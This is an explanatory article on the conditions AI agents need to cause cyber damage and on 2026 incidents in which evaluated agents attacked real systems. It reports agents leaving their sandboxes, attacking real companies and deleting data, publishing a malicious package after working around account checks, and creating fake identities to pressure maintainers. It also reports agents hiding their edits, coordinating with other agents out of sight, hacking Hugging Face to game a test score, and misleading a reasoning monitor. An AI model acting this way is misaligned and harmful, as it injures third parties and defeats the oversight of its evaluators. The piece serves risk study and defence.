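# What AI agents need to cause real cyber damage: network reach, vulnerable systems and how studies measure them

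## From a capable agent to actual damage

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can take many steps without a person directing each one. Agents can now break into computer systems that researchers build for testing, and governments and AI developers measure how well they do it. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had gained access to the network.

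Each qualifier in that sentence names a condition the attack needed. AISI gave the model network access and told it to attack. The simulated company was vulnerable because its systems had flaws to find. It was weakly defended because nobody was monitoring it, the usual defensive software was missing, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. It was also small, and a small company has fewer machines for an attacker to get through and usually less to lose. The finding does not cover cases where any of these conditions is missing. AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

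To break into a network, an attacker needs network reach, which is the set of machines, services and people it can contact from where it runs. That set must contain a vulnerability, a flaw in software, configuration or credentials that allows unauthorised actions, such as outdated software on a mail server or a password that an employee uses everywhere. A flaw that has been published, usually along with a fix, is a known vulnerability, while one unknown to the people who could fix it is a zero-day. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw to gain access or control. A successful exploit gives the attacker a foothold, a starting position inside the target's network. The attacker must still reach what it is after, such as a customer database several machines further in, and active defence, meaning people or software that watch the network and respond, may remove the attacker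 before it gets there.

Tests reproduce parts of this. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to retrieve hidden data, the flag, from a prepared target. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used flags that were random strings no model could guess. They counted a success when the string appeared in the agent's commands or output, so scoring needed no judgement. Such tasks mostly test one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can attempt a whole attack. AISI's main range has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Uplift is the difference between what a human attacker achieves with access to AI and what the same attacker achieves without it.

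### Expected loss as a product

The conditions combine by multiplication:

**expected loss = targets attempted × share reachable × share with a usable weakness × chance of reaching the objective before being stopped × average loss**

Here is an example with invented numbers. An attacker uses an agent to target 1,000 companies. The agent can contact 90% of them, and 10% of those have a weakness it can use. In half of the companies with a weakness, the attack succeeds before anyone stops it. That makes 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 45 successful attacks. If each causes a loss of $20,000, the total loss is $900,000.

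If half of the weak companies install their updates, the third factor drops from 0.1 to 0.05 and the loss drops to $450,000. Halving any other factor would have the same effect, for example by cutting the attacker's list to 500 companies or by keeping better backups so that each successful attack costs $10,000. If any factor is zero, the loss is zero, so even a very capable agent can't steal anything without a network connection.

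The factors differ more in how far they can raise the loss, because three of them are fractions and cannot exceed 1. Perfect reach would raise the loss only from $900,000 to $1 million. If every reachable company had a usable weakness, the loss would be ten times as large. The number of targets is limited only by the number of companies in the world. The fourth factor, how often the agent succeeds against a weak target, is roughly what a cyber range measures, and raising it to 1 would by itself only double the loss, to $1.8 million. A more capable agent would probably raise other factors too. One that finds zero-days makes more targets count as weak, and one that is cheap to run lets the attacker try more of them.

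The easiest mistake is to forget that each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The 10% in the example is a share of the companies the agent can reach, not of all 1,000. Suppose a survey finds 100 weak companies among the 1,000, but 60 of them are among the 100 the agent cannot reach. Their owners may have put off updates because the machines were hidden from the internet. Only 40 weak companies are then within reach, the agent succeeds against 20, and the loss is $400,000. Using the survey's 10% would give more than twice that figure. It is also possible to underestimate the loss. A company that neglects its updates probably neglects its alarms too, so an agent may succeed more often against weak companies than against companies in general. The average loss must also be calculated only over the companies the agent succeeds against, which may be the ones with the least worth stealing.

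*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure but groups the pieces differently. It multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then splits the probability of success into a probability for each phase, conditional on success in all the earlier ones. If the phase probabilities really are conditional, multiplying them follows from the chain rule of probability and needs no further assumption, but conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between phases, and they call their parameter values illustrative priors.

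Long attacks make the problem worse. An agent that got each of 32 steps right 98% of the time would finish about half of its attacks, and at 95% it would finish fewer than one in five. But an attacker who has found one way of moving between machines can often reuse it, so the fifth move may be much easier than the first. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divide attacks into the 14 tactics of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and ask experts for a single probability covering every use of a tactic within an attack. This avoids multiplying a first-try success rate by itself, but it asks experts a cruder question.

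There may be several ways into a target, and the attacker needs only one. If a deceptive email would work on 5% of targets and a software flaw on 10%, and the two are independent, then 14.5% of targets have at least one usable weakness (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). A test that gives the agent only one route can therefore understate how many targets are vulnerable to it.

So far the formula gives the loss from an attacker who uses AI, which is larger than the loss *due to* AI. Estimating the loss due to AI requires running the formula twice, with and without the agent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same attacker without an agent would have managed only 200 companies, with a 0.3 chance against each weak one. The attacker would then expect 5.4 successes and cause $108,000 in losses, so the agent accounts for $792,000 of the $900,000. Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways AI can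 widen that gap: more attacks, a better chance per attack, and access to larger or better-defended victims. In seven of their nine scenarios, the AI of the time raised the estimated risk, and no single factor explained the increase in all of them. These estimates come from running experts' and language models' guesses through a simulation, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

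The formula also assumes that one success does not create the next, which is false of attacks that spread by themselves.

### Is passing a test evidence of risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that an agent's score on a capability test is not evidence of real-world risk, or is at least far weaker evidence than many researchers have assumed. Risk assessment in other fields involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating how bad the consequences will be. Choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard. The score helps estimate how often the hazard will occur, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But it doesn't measure whether the tool saves them money, lets them attack more victims at once, is easy enough for them to operate, or helps them get past existing defences. It also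 doesn't measure how bad the consequences would be.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to obtain passwords or money. Phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably in 2023, even though ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave scammers a way to write fluent email for almost nothing. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, recorded a slow rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a company that gave away web domains. Perhaps the difficulty of writing emails was never what limited phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an older argument by Cormac Herley that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a benchmark for persuasive email measures the wrong skill.

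This evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. A count of complaints does not show who or what wrote the emails, and the paper acknowledges that adoption may simply have been slow. The paper also reports a test of three chatbots from 2024 on 100 requests that an attacker might make. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and gave correct answers to between a third and just over half. The paper still rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques but did not let a complete novice run an attack. That rating applied to chatbots, and the paper warned that automating the later stages of a ransomware attack would be more worrying. Its logical point still holds, because a perfect score on one factor in the product does not determine the size of the others.

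The standard reply is that capability tests give early warning. Nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will turn out to be dangerous, and loss statistics are available only after the damage is done. Past test results give this reply some support. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Counts of complaints or insurance claims would not have shown that change. Lukošiūtė and Swanda raise this objection themselves and accept that any framework for assessing risk will miss things. They answer that researchers still have to choose what to work on, and should choose by likely harm.

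The reply seems right as a reason for running the tests, but it does not refute the original claim. A warning that one factor has risen is useful, but it does not measure the product of all the factors. Failure on an easy test can be more informative than success. If an agent cannot beat a vulnerable network with nobody guarding it, it will presumably do no better against a guarded one. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind used similar reasoning in 2025 to conclude that an early Gemini 2.0 model could not carry out a complete attack, after it solved 12 of their 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest. Even this inference needs care, because an attacker may build better tools around the model than the testers did, or pay for more computing. AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have got further on its ranges with a larger computing allowance.

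### What an agent can do, what it adds, and what attackers do

Much of the disagreement about AI and hacking comes from confusing three questions that need different kinds of study. The first is what an agent can do alone. Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges give evidence about whether it can exploit a weakness and reach its objective. The second is how much AI adds to a person's abilities, which requires a trial comparing people who have it with people who don't. The third is what attackers actually do, which only observation can answer.

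Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, show how much the answers to the first two questions can differ. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from September 2025 to January 2026, in which half of the 157 participants had access to AI models. The uplift was generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with AI or without. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges with newer models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and a person did little more than restart stuck processes.

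The comparison doesn't show that people get in the way, because the trial used 2025 models and the retest used 2026 ones, so the model changed as well as how much it did by itself. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install the agent can now do what the trial's participants could not. That is plausible, but the retest included no novices. The challenges also had no active defenders, and the researchers want future tests to include them.

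Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from companies that monitor their own products or customers, and it is hard to use to estimate losses. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Many of the uses they list are mundane, such as looking up published vulnerabilities or getting help with a script, and they concluded in 2025 that AI was giving attackers speed and scale more than new abilities. Anthropic has reported 13,873 observations of malicious activity, along with an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025 that attackers had used an AI agent to orchestrate. The campaign's range of techniques was comparable to that of attackers Anthropic rates as medium-risk, but the agent's role in running them was distinctive.

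These totals count only events that somebody noticed. They leave out attempts that failed unseen and the money lost when an attack succeeded. Statements that something has not happened are limited in the same way. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes an international expert assessment from February 2026, which said that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". That was two months before AISI published its results on Mythos Preview. The lack of reports could mean that nobody had tried such an attack, that attempts had failed, or that the victims never learned an agent had attacked them.

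## Network reach, and what happened when test agents had internet access

An agent can attack only what it can contact, so whoever decides where it runs, which in capability tests is the evaluator, also limits who can get hurt. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each learned that agents had attacked real systems or real people during tests it had run or tests of its models. Some of those agents had more network access than anyone intended, while others used the access they were given for purposes the evaluators hadn't intended.

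### Levels of reach

An agent with no network connection can still study software. An evaluator can give it a program and ask it to find a flaw or write an exploit that works on a local copy. The agent's work can't affect anyone outside the test environment until a person takes the result out.

A closed test network gives an agent other machines to find and break into. Cyber ranges need at least this level of network access, and so do capture-the-flag tasks with the flag on a separate machine.

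Limited outbound access lets the agent download resources such as security tools, software packages or descriptions of known vulnerabilities, while a filter blocks everything else. This access is hard to keep narrow because software registries and code-hosting sites publish what their users send them, so an agent that can download from such a site may also be able to upload to it.

A foothold in an organisation's network lets an agent also reach internal servers that no outsider can contact. Tests often give the agent this foothold at the start, as AISI's did for Mythos Preview.

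Open internet access lets an agent reach every public-facing system in the world, along with the people who read email, review code and answer messages. It does not let the agent reach the customer database on a company's internal network. An agent with a foothold inside that network may be able to contact only 50 machines and still do more harm to the company than an agent that can contact millions from outside.

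Reach can also grow during an attack, because each machine the agent takes over lets it contact whatever that machine can contact:

**new reach = old reach + everything the captured machine can contact**

Suppose an agent can contact only ten test machines, but one of them has a forgotten connection to the internet. If the agent can break into that machine, it can reach the whole internet. Something close to this happened in a test of an internal research model at Anthropic. The model was supposed to reach only its targets, through a gateway, but the targets had internet access and the model could route its traffic through them. The last section multiplied the reachable share by the weak share, but the two are not independent, because a weakness in one reachable machine can bring many others within reach.

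An agent can sometimes compromise victims without contacting them directly by publishing software that their machines install automatically.

### Accounts, payments and identity checks

An agent that can open a website may still be unable to use it. Many services require an account, which requires an email address, and the email provider may ask for a phone number, which can cost money. These checks exist mainly to make abuse tedious and expensive for people.

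A transcript that Anthropic released shows in unusual detail how an agent worked through obstacles like these. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It reached the internet at action 30 of a run that lasted 1,881 actions, and by action 69 it had settled on its plan. It then tried one email provider after another. When it needed a phone number, it looked for a free one and failed. It then tried to get money for a paid one, using payment credentials it had come across and searching for cryptocurrency, but that failed too. It finally found a free email provider that PyPI accepted, and it published the package at around action 1,400.

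The agent spent about 1,300 actions, or 70% of the run, on the checks before it got through. The payment check held, but the email check failed because the agent needed only one lenient provider. A person might well have given up long before the thousandth step, while the agent needed only computing time to continue. The delay left many hours in which someone could have stopped the run, but nobody was watching. This is one run by one model, so it can't show how often such checks defeat an agent, though it suggests that they are better at delaying agents than at stopping them.

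### Why evaluators allow internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two reasons for connecting test agents to the internet. Agents need to download tools, and a test without internet access may understate what a model can do, because a capable human attacker would have that access. To measure the most a model can do, AISI also switches off cyber classifiers, the filters developers place around released models to block harmful requests.

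Giving a test agent internet access puts people outside the test at risk if the agent does not stay within its task. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

Evaluators can imitate the internet instead, but a good imitation is expensive and never complete. The more realistic the test, the harder it also is for an agent to tell whether a system it reaches is part of the test or real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) makes this point in the models' defence, noting that test ranges commonly include realistic details, so a real company's server may not look out of place to a model that has been told it is in a simulation.

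How much realism internet access adds depends on what is being tested. To test whether an agent can work its way through a simulated company's network, evaluators can install the tools beforehand or allow only certain downloads, and they lose little realism. Tests of whether an agent can research an organisation from public sources or deceive its staff have no easy substitute for real websites and people, and there is no acceptable way to use those without consent. AISI granted internet access mainly so that agents could get tools, which narrower access could probably have supplied. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Internet access used to be the default, but AISI now says evaluators must justify it each time, and it is building similar fine-grained controls into its cyber ranges.

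### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic responded by searching all 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have got online. It found three incidents across six runs. The tests were all capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations for AI developers.

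The models were meant to reach only a closed test network. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. The models actually had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In one test, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one, and attacked it. Anthropic reported in July that the model had taken credentials and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. Anthropic's longer September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model recognised at some point in each of the four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

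The package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI belongs to a different test. The simulation included a document with instructions for the fictional company's employees to install a package that did not exist, so the model supplied it. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it during that time. One of them, a scanner at a security company, leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database. Mythos 5 had no prior knowledge of this company. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them. If so, the count is weak evidence of how many ordinary users such a package would reach. The incident still shows that an attacker can get into a company's systems even through a machine built to handle malicious software.

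The internal research model lost its target partway through because the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for it, scanned about 9,000 targets, and broke into a company's internet-facing application. It eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Breaking into one company after scanning about 9,000 targets doesn't show how common weak systems are, because the model was searching for a flag and had no reason to test every machine it found.

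Anthropic says that in all three incidents the models got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and endpoints (addresses at which a server accepts requests from other programs) that required no login. They did not find or use any complex vulnerability. Although these were some of the most capable models of their time, the attacks needed very little of that capability once the models could contact a carelessly protected system. By the end of July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

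In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a batch of runs with internet access that its original search had missed. The batch included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The search found the known cases again, which is some reason to trust it, although a Claude model was in effect checking the work of other Claude models.

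### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models. Claude had said repeatedly that the systems it was attacking were simulated, and Anthropic accepted that Claude believed this. It concluded that the model had been misinformed about its situation and had followed its instructions. In September, Anthropic withdrew that account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now faults the models for tending to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for being willing to risk harm to finish the task.

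The case for the revision is strongest for Mythos 5, which could recognise signs of a real system but mostly didn't do so during the run. Anthropic's researchers showed each tool output from the run, without its surrounding context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

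The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of replays with or without the extra evidence. The model always abandoned its original way of publishing the package only when a line of output stated that a host was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of those replays.

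Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly concluded that the company was real, but assumed it was a legitimate target because it shared the fictional company's name and could be reached from the exercise network. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, when Anthropic presented it as a reason for cautious optimism. When the researchers replayed the run from the point at which the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. Anthropic notes that it might still have stopped later, if each further step gave it another chance to stop. The model stopped far more reliably when the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. It then gave up every time within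 four turns of finding its target gone.

These experiments have weaknesses. A replay begins in the middle of a run, so the model starts with a history of its own bad decisions and may simply continue the pattern. Language models did most of the grading. Anthropic also looked for signs of hidden doubt in the models' internal activity, but it calls the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own. The experiments do undermine the July explanation, since a model that was merely misinformed should have changed course when it got better information, but they don't establish that Mythos 5 knew the truth and hid it.

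Instructions alone may not reliably keep a test agent within scope. In July, Anthropic thought it likely that Claude would never have gone online if the prompt had clearly set out which systems were in scope. But when the researchers inserted a reminder of the scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step and 40% of the time if three turns had passed. A clear rule in the original prompt might work better than one inserted after the model has gone astray, but it would be hundreds of actions old by the time it mattered. Closing the connection would not have depended on the model following an instruction, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

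METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives it access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees for an initial eight weeks. Until METR reports, nearly everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them.

### AISI's agents and the people they tried to deceive

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts at two cyber ranges. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the seven, says the prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what they could and could not do with the open internet.

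In ten of the 122 runs, agents went out of scope, taking 19 separate actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

The most serious episode was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust and use. A Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code for an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code.

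Here the agent was trying to exploit people's trust, a weakness that no scan for outdated software would have found. People also prevented the damage. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected a file opened it in an isolated environment built for handling suspicious files. AISI found no resulting harm, but reports that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances and that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

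The out-of-scope activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not detect it until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A monitor designed to track the evaluation itself might have caught the agent days earlier, and AISI is now introducing one.

Agents went out of scope partly because the task sometimes looked impossible. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Anthropic's cases were similar, in that one model could not reach its target, another's target had shut down, and a third could not abort its task. An unreachable goal and an open connection seem to be a particularly bad combination. But some of AISI's agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task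 properly.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and material it had created. Later agents found and used these messages. AISI had isolated the runs from its other internal systems, but agents in different runs could still communicate through the public website they could all reach.

AISI said in August that it was not certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. It planned an independent review by METR, and the two were still settling the scope. Like Anthropic, AISI then shifted its attention from the test environment to the model. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, its own follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the supply-chain attack.

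### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI meant to keep its agents in an isolated environment. CyberScoop reports that they got out through an unknown software flaw and reached production systems, which serve real users, at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said its agents had compromised four services in all, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.

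The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The victim therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. In Anthropic's cases, Anthropic discovered its involvement before the victims knew about the attacks.

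The Hugging Face attack was also far larger than Anthropic's incidents, each of which involved a single agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. They apparently attacked Hugging Face to get a better test result.

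This case is evidence about capability in a way that Anthropic's cases are not, because OpenAI's agents had to overcome a barrier that evaluators had set up to contain them. Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open and encountered weak passwords. Evaluators have usually treated a closed network as a fixed limit on reach, but with models at this level, they also need to test whether the network stays closed.

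Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a simpler accident involving OpenAI's models. During a test at Irregular, the models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Almost the same thing happened with Opus 4.7. Because two developers' models made the same error in the same company's tests, the accidents suggest a problem with how the tests were built as much as with either model. Checking that invented company names are not already in use would be an easy precaution.

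### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

After its July incident, AISI tested whether a newer OpenAI model would attempt the same sort of attack in a simulated environment. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September, AISI reported that Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

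Astra's system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

Both results can be correct. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it reflects skill as well as willingness. A model that tried equally often but succeeded more would score higher. Astra may also respect a limit in one kind of task and ignore it in another. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, which OpenAI names as a limitation of its own results. This could distort the result of AISI's simulation in either direction, since a model might behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, or attack freely because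 it has worked out that nobody can get hurt. Full simulation protects the public but makes this ambiguity worse.

### Why none of these figures is a rate for ordinary use

The available figures differ so much that they clearly don't measure one underlying tendency.

| Test | Model | Runs with out-of-scope or harmful action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's July review of past evaluations | several Claude models | 6 of 141,006 (0.004%) |
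| AISI, July 2026, live internet | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| AISI, July 2026, live internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Anthropic's replication, with no solution in scope | Mythos 5 | about 80% |
| Anthropic's replication, with no solution in scope | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | about 30% |
| AISI, September 2026, full simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| AISI, September 2026, full simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
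| OpenAI's test of going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| OpenAI's test of going beyond the authorised target | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs at AISI. It took severely harmful action in about four fifths of runs in Anthropic's replication, which gave it no legitimate way to succeed. Sol's figure ranges from 3% to 48%. Sol looks safer than Astra in AISI's simulation but much less safe in OpenAI's test.

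The tiny rate in the first row is the easiest figure to misread. An agent can attack a real company only if it has a working connection, and in these cases something had usually blocked its intended route first. Anthropic has not said how many of the 141,006 runs had both a working connection and a blocked route. If the number were 100, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the relevant rate would be 6 in 100, more than a thousand times the rate in the table. The count of 6 was also too low, because the search had missed a batch of transcripts.

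A standard margin of error around AISI's figure of 10 in 122 runs would be too narrow, because it assumes that the runs were independent. Later agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind, so one agent's misconduct made the next one's more likely. The prompt errors also affected only some of the runs.

Ordinary use differs from these tests in ways that mostly lower the risk of an accident. The evaluators had told the agents to break into something, which most users don't do, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The models in the incidents also ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic later found that the cyber classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely. A separate filter in its coding product, which looks for dangerous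 autonomous actions, would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

The figures in the table measure how often an agent strays beyond its instructions, so they don't cover deliberate misuse, where an attacker instructs the agent to break into a real company. The model's judgement about scope then protects the target only if it leads the model to refuse. The incidents are still relevant to misuse because, in three of Anthropic's cases, the agents needed only an open internet connection and some badly protected systems, with no person choosing the victims or guiding the attack.

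## How many vulnerable systems are exposed, and for how long

The agents in Anthropic's incidents got in through weak passwords and servers that required no login. An attacker's chance of finding such a system depends on how many there are and how long each one stays vulnerable, which depends largely on what the owner has to do to fix it.

### What removes each kind of weakness

Owners remove a known vulnerability by installing an update. They first have to know which machines run the vulnerable software, and may have to test the update and interrupt a service people are using. Some old devices never get an update because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them, so their owners have to replace them or take them off the internet.

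Suppliers can't fix a misconfiguration or a weak password by sending an update. Someone has to notice it and change it, which can be hard even for experts. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, models attacked a copy of AISI's own research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. One model chained five steps to reach other users' data, using less than £150 of computing. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed it.

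A zero-day has no fix until the supplier learns of the flaw and writes one. In early October 2026, attackers took over a fully patched Ivanti Connect Secure device, which lets employees reach a company's network from outside. They combined three flaws. On 13 October CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed one of them as exploited, according to SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*. At that point Ivanti had fixed only two of the three. It had fixed all three by early November, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026). Until then, an owner who installed every update on the day it came out was still exposed.

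People's susceptibility to deception is the hardest weakness to remove. Training helps somewhat, and a company can limit how much damage one deceived employee can do. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 16% of breaches began with phishing and another 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, often by phone. In data that Anthropic gave Verizon, phishing made up 44% of the ways attackers sought AI help with getting into a network. But AI has not visibly changed phishing's share of breaches, which has barely moved in several years.

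### How researchers count weak systems

Internet-wide scanners try to connect to public addresses and record the responses. Verizon used such scans and found between 45,000 and 50,000 unsupported wireless modems whose management page was open to the internet. Mining companies and utilities often use modems like these to connect remote equipment. A scan cannot detect machines behind a firewall, so it gives little information about what an agent with a foothold could attack. Checking for weak passwords would also require trying to log in, which would be unauthorised.

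Companies that scan their own machines from the inside see much more than outside scans can. Verizon's figures on patching combine such scans from more than 13,000 organisations. Organisations that pay for scanning probably patch faster than those that don't, so the figures likely overstate how fast organisations patch in general.

CISA keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that it has evidence attackers are using. It held 1,526 entries in February 2026. Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026) reports that CISA added ten flaws on 25 November and gave federal agencies three days to fix eight of them. Suppliers and researchers publish about 200 new vulnerabilities a day, or roughly 73,000 a year, so only a very small share enters the catalogue.

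Some flaws are missing from CISA's catalogue because nobody exploits them, and others because CISA doesn't know they are being exploited or hasn't yet acted. In Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026), Ryan Dewhurst, who runs the exploitation-tracking company KEVIntel, warns private companies that the catalogue is incomplete and biased towards US federal agencies. KEVIntel looks for further cases of exploitation with honeypots, decoy machines that record attempts to break into them.

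CISA's listing of a flaw doesn't show that attacks on it are succeeding. CISA listed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, on 26 October 2026. Three days earlier, the security company CrowdStrike said it had seen probing and failed attempts but no successful attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. CrowdStrike explained that attackers had to adapt the published exploit code to each target's PHP version and supporting software.

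Breach records show how attackers got in, which scans can't, but they leave out attacks that failed and attacks that nobody noticed or reported. Verizon collected more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from the year ending in October 2025. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk analyst who contributed an appendix to Verizon's report, warns against reading its percentages as probabilities. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches, but that doesn't mean a company has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack.

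### Breaches that begin with an exploited flaw

Attackers began 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% the year before. These figures exclude breaches caused by error or by insiders misusing their access. The share that began with stolen or weak credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was the first time in the report's 19-year history that credentials were not the most common starting point.

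Credential abuse fell partly because Verizon began tracking pretexting as a separate way in. Without that change, credential abuse would have stood at 16%. Attackers also abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, so credentials matter more than their share of initial entries suggests. An agent that gets in through a software flaw may still need a password to go further.

I would not read too much into the size of the rise in exploitation.

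Verizon also collected more bulk data from large extortion and espionage campaigns, in which a single flaw in popular software can lead to hundreds of victims.

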